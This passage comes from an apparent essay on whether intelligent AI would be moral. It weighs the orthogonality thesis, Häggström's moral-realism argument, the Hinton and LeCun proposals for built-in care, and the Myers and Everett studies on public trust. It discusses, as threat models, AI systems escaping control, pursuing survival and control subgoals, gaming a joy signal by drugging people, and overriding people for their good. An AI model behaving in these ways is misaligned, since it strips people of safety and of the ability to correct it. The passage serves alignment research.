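So both premises can use "intelligence" to mean broad instrumental intelligence, in which case the argument doesn't equivocate. Its defenders must still show that engineers could build a machine with this kind of intelligence and that people would lose control of it. Müller and Cannon can also deny that a machine that thinks so broadly would keep its goals fixed in practice.

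Goal integrity is the weakest part of the reply, because it assumes that the machine has a definite final goal from the start. By Häggström's standard, any machine that abandoned its goal after reflection must have had a different final goal all along, so nothing a machine did could count against his claim. He concedes that this makes his answer to Lindenfors somewhat circular. He also says that people may not have final goals at all, which would explain why we change our aims so often. The aims of a machine trained on human writing might change just as often, and the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o suggest that they could change for the worse as well as for the better.

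### What morality would have to be like

Häggström allows that his reply would fail if morality had a certain hold on every intelligent agent. Three things would have to be true:

- There is an objectively correct morality (moral realism).
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what it is (he calls this moral cognitivism, a term that usually has a different meaning in philosophy).
- Any such agent that knows what is right will act on it (moral internalism).

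He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The argument against risk depends on all three claims, and philosophers dispute each of them. If each claim independently had a 60% chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be 0.6³, or about 22%.

Even a superintelligence that acted on the correct morality might destroy us. That morality could turn out to be hedonistic utilitarianism, on which we should produce as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. A superintelligence that followed it might convert all the matter it could reach, including our bodies, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom considered this possibility in 2014 and suggested a compromise in which the machine would leave us the Milky Way and convert nearly everything else. Müller and Cannon also admit that a superintelligent being might conclude that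 human extinction was for the best, though they don't defend that conclusion.

Häggström describes a possibility, which Armstrong suggested to him, between complete freedom and a single correct morality. Reflection might lead machines towards one of several stable goals, depending on where they started, just as rain that falls on different sides of a ridge ends up in different rivers. Designers would then have to find out which of these goals were good for people and start the machine where reflection would lead it to a good one.

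Häggström argues that the risk of extinction isn't zero as long as the Tall Order might be false, though he doesn't claim to know that it is. Suppose the risk would be 15% if the Tall Order were false and zero if it were true. With a 22% chance that it is true, the risk is 0.78 × 15%, or about 12%. Uncertainty about ethics therefore lowers the risk somewhat but leaves most of it. But the calculation depends on the 15%, which comes from neither the orthogonality thesis nor Häggström's reply.

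### From reflecting on goals to caring about people

Müller and Cannon make a good case that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals. But this would protect us only if the machine examined its final goal, not just its plans, and did so before causing great harm. A machine that spent a century on Go before deciding that Go didn't matter would have changed its mind too late. The machine would also need a standard other than its current goal to judge that goal by, the standard would have to favour people, and the machine would have to act on the result.

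Their evidence comes from human beings, and it supports only the claim that reflection can change goals, not that it leads everyone to the same ones. Two patriots on opposite sides of a border could each think hard about their loyalties for years and remain loyal to their own countries. Reflection has made many people kinder and led others to fanaticism.

When people become kinder through reflection, they often rely on concerns they already have. Müller and Cannon describe an adult who lets a child win at chess after realising that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game. The adult already cared about the child's enjoyment and only needed to notice that it mattered more than winning. A machine that had never cared about anyone's enjoyment could notice the same facts about the child and have no reason to let the child win. The psychopathic offenders in earlier studies gave ordinary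 answers to moral dilemmas, and there is little sign that thinking about them had made the offenders care.

Readers raised similar points with Müller and Cannon in an online discussion of their paper. One asked them to imagine someone who is certain that the people around him are unconscious simulations, and that all real people will suffer forever unless White wins a particular game of Go. Bribing or killing the simulated people to help White would then seem sensible to him, and no remark about honour or fair play would change his mind. A machine that only valued winning at Go would have the same attitude without the strange beliefs.

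Müller and Cannon replied to other readers that they assumed the results of reflecting on goals would not be random. But a process can be far from random and still end terribly for us, for example if every machine that reflected came to regard people as a waste of energy. They also said that they had looked for the best argument for existential risk and found it inadequate, but had not tried to show that there was no such risk. One of them accepted that the first premise was that superintelligence would definitely escape control, and that a weaker premise, that it might, could be enough for an argument with a different structure.

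That weaker argument avoids most of the dispute. It needs only a fair chance that people lose control of a machine and a fair chance that its goals are bad for us when they do. The possibility of moral reflection affects the second probability, but it is reassuring only if we have some reason to expect the whole series of steps to occur.

### Defining the danger away

Someone could avoid the argument by defining "intelligence" to include morality. Hattiangadi, for example, holds that a machine without the capacity for moral action would only be an "ersatz-AGI". If she is right about what "intelligence" means, no AGI is amoral, and an amoral superintelligence is a contradiction.

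This changes what we may call the machine but not what it can do. Suppose a system writes software, runs laboratories, persuades investors and plans decades ahead better than any person, and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies. We could say it has "optimising power" instead of intelligence. The first premise would then be about optimising power, and people would be just as unable to control the system. Similarly, we could decide that only people with good intentions count as surgeons, but that wouldn't make patients any safer from a skilled organ thief.

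Bostrom gives this as a reason for defining intelligence instrumentally. Whether a machine is fully rational or morally justified may be important, but he warns that such questions shouldn't make us overlook systems that fail these tests and are "nevertheless very powerful".

Müller and Cannon nearly concede the point in their conclusion. They say that highly capable instrumental AI could cause significant damage if people designed or used it badly, and that this might be a catastrophic risk, but they deny that such a system would be a general superintelligence. The correct label wouldn't matter to the people harmed, although Müller and Cannon are right that the type of system affects how we should try to control it.

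A causal link between morality and intelligence would protect us. If a machine couldn't plan or persuade well without also caring about people, an amoral machine would be weaker and could do less harm. But whether such a link exists is a factual question that a definition can't settle. The evidence from fine-tuned models counts against such a link, at least for the abilities those models kept.

Building morality into the definition of AGI could even weaken safety laws. Suppose a law required outside inspections for any "AGI" and defined the term to include moral motivation. A company whose system had no such motivation could argue that the law didn't apply, so inspectors would miss the systems they most needed to see. A safety law would do better to refer to abilities, such as the ability to break into computer networks, and to deal with values separately.

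### Maternal instincts and built-in objectives

If good values don't come with capability, people have to supply them. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, proposed that developers give AI "maternal instincts." *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Hinton expects any intelligent AI agent to quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. This is close to Bostrom's instrumental convergence. Hinton doubts that people can stay in charge by dominating machines more intelligent than they are.

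His reason is that a baby controlling its mother is the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He says that most superintelligent "mothers" wouldn't want to get rid of their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. Goal integrity supports this, because an agent that cares about people can foresee that it would protect them less if it stopped caring, which gives it a reason to keep caring. Crest Africa also quotes him as saying that researchers have concentrated on making AI smarter, though "intelligence is just one part of a being".

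The comparison with mothers has problems. A baby can get its mother out of bed by crying, but she decides what it eats, where it sleeps and what it may put in its mouth. A machine that cared for us in this way might constantly overrule us for our own good, and unlike babies, we might never grow up and take charge of our own lives. Some mothers also neglect or harm their children, and many would put their own child ahead of someone else's. Hinton says only that most of the machines would keep the maternal instinct, and one powerful exception might do great harm.

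Hinton also said, according to Entrepreneur, that he didn't know how to create the instinct technically but that researchers had to work on it. Training a model to talk like a loving parent wouldn't be enough, because a model can understand emotions very well without being disposed to look after anyone.

LeCun, then at Meta, called the proposal a simplified version of what he had been recommending for years. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun wants "objective-driven AI", systems whose architecture allows them to act only to achieve their objectives, within strict guardrails. The guardrails would include empathy and subservience to humans, and many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near them while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun compares these guardrails to the instincts that evolution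 gave animals and people.

Hinton and LeCun both assume that care for people has to come from somewhere other than intelligence, but Hinton wants a machine that is more powerful than we are and looks after us, while LeCun wants one that takes orders. LeCun's two main guardrails, subservience and empathy, can conflict, as they would if a hospital manager ordered the machine to turn away the sickest patients. If subservience comes first, the machine will harm people whenever someone tells it to. If empathy comes first, the machine isn't fully subservient, and its designers have to trust its judgment about when to disobey.

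LeCun's simple rules are easier to specify than a maternal instinct, but they only cover what the designers thought of. A rule about kitchen knives, for example, doesn't cover a pan of boiling oil. This matters more for an AGI than for a narrow system, because a machine that can do a wider range of tasks will meet more situations that nobody wrote a rule for.

More general drives could cover new situations, but they are hard to specify correctly. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* criticises an earlier version of the design. In that version, a module assigns a cost to each state of the world, and the machine tries to keep the cost low over the long run. One drive LeCun suggests building into this module makes the machine feel good "when perceiving joy in nearby humans", to motivate empathy.

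A machine with this drive might cheer people up. It might also drug them, surround itself with actors, or avoid anyone with a good reason to be sad, because it would perceive joy in each case. Stuart Russell calls this kind of failure the King Midas problem, after the king who got exactly what he asked for. A human parent can also be tempted to quiet a crying child with sweets instead of finding out what is wrong, but most parents care about the child as well as stopping the crying. The drive would have to make the machine care about people's welfare, not just the signs of it, and nobody has shown how to specify such a drive.

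Goal integrity makes mistakes of this kind more serious, because it would lead an intelligent machine to protect slightly wrong values as firmly as good ones. Current models have nearly the opposite weakness, since a little narrow training can undo much of their good conduct, an effect called emergent misalignment. So developers would need values that are hard to damage by accident but that people can still correct.

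### Whether people expect smarter machines to be kinder

Someone who sees a machine solve a hard problem may also trust it to mean well, which is risky if intelligence and morality are separable. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered studies, including four pilots, that tested whether people make this assumption. It gives a total of 3,895 participants, but the sample sizes it lists add up to 3,913.

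In the five main studies, participants in the United Kingdom read about a hypothetical AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. In some studies, different groups read that experts had found that the AI or Tom had very high or very low intelligence. In others, each participant rated either the AI or Tom twice, before and after a breakthrough (a pill, in Tom's case) that raised intelligence from very low to superhuman.

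People rated the more intelligent agents as more moral, but perhaps only because they expected a clever machine to understand moral rules. Myers and Everett therefore separated moral competence from moral motivation in the last three studies. They asked participants how well the agent knew moral norms, predicted good and bad outcomes, and explained its actions (competence), and how much it wanted to avoid harm, help others and be fair (motivation). They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

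In one of these studies, 362 people gave ratings on a seven-point scale before and after the breakthrough. The average changes, which follow from the published statistical model, were roughly as follows:

| Rating | Tom | OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Danger | +0.5 | −0.4 |

Participants expected a more intelligent machine to know more about ethics and also to care more about people. They expected moral motivation to rise about twice as much for the AI as for Tom. They trusted the AI much more after the breakthrough, while the small change in their trust in Tom could have been due to chance. The evidence that they saw the AI as less dangerous was weak.

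In the final study, 365 people directly rated how the breakthrough would change each trait, on a scale from −50 (drastically reduced) to 50 (drastically increased). The average expected change was 0.92 standard deviations above zero for the AI's moral motivation and 1.25 for its moral competence. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 82% of participants expected motivation to increase. Those who expected a larger increase in motivation also tended to expect a larger increase in trustworthiness. Expecting more competence didn't predict this once the analysis accounted for motivation.

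Greater intelligence made AI seem more dangerous in some of the nine studies, including the final one, less dangerous in two, and no different in others. Myers and Everett suggest that the results varied because people think a more capable machine could do more harm but would want to do less.

Some features of the design may have exaggerated the effect. Participants who were told only that a machine had become brilliant may have used its intelligence to judge its fairness because they had no other information. Starting from a machine of very low intelligence also left a lot of room for moral ratings to rise, since a system too simple to know what harm is can hardly be concerned with avoiding it. In one pilot, the intelligent AI had made a breakthrough in vaccine research, which might itself have made the AI seem benevolent, though the later studies avoided this. Participants rated only imaginary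 agents, and the studies didn't test whether they would rely on a real system. Most participants were British, so people elsewhere might answer differently.

The inference may also be less mistaken than Myers and Everett's term for it, "moral illusion", suggests. The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, so someone can accept it and still expect intelligent machines to be better behaved on average. Myers and Everett cite research in which the more capable of today's models agree more closely with human moral judgments. They attribute this largely to developers' work on training and testing the models. A person who assumes that a more capable chatbot is better behaved may therefore often be right, but would be wrong about a capable model released without safety training.

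Myers and Everett also worry that if voters and politicians think smarter machines automatically become kinder, they may see less need to pay for the safety work that makes current models behave well. The studies measured people's expectations, not their support for regulation, so this prediction is plausible but untested.
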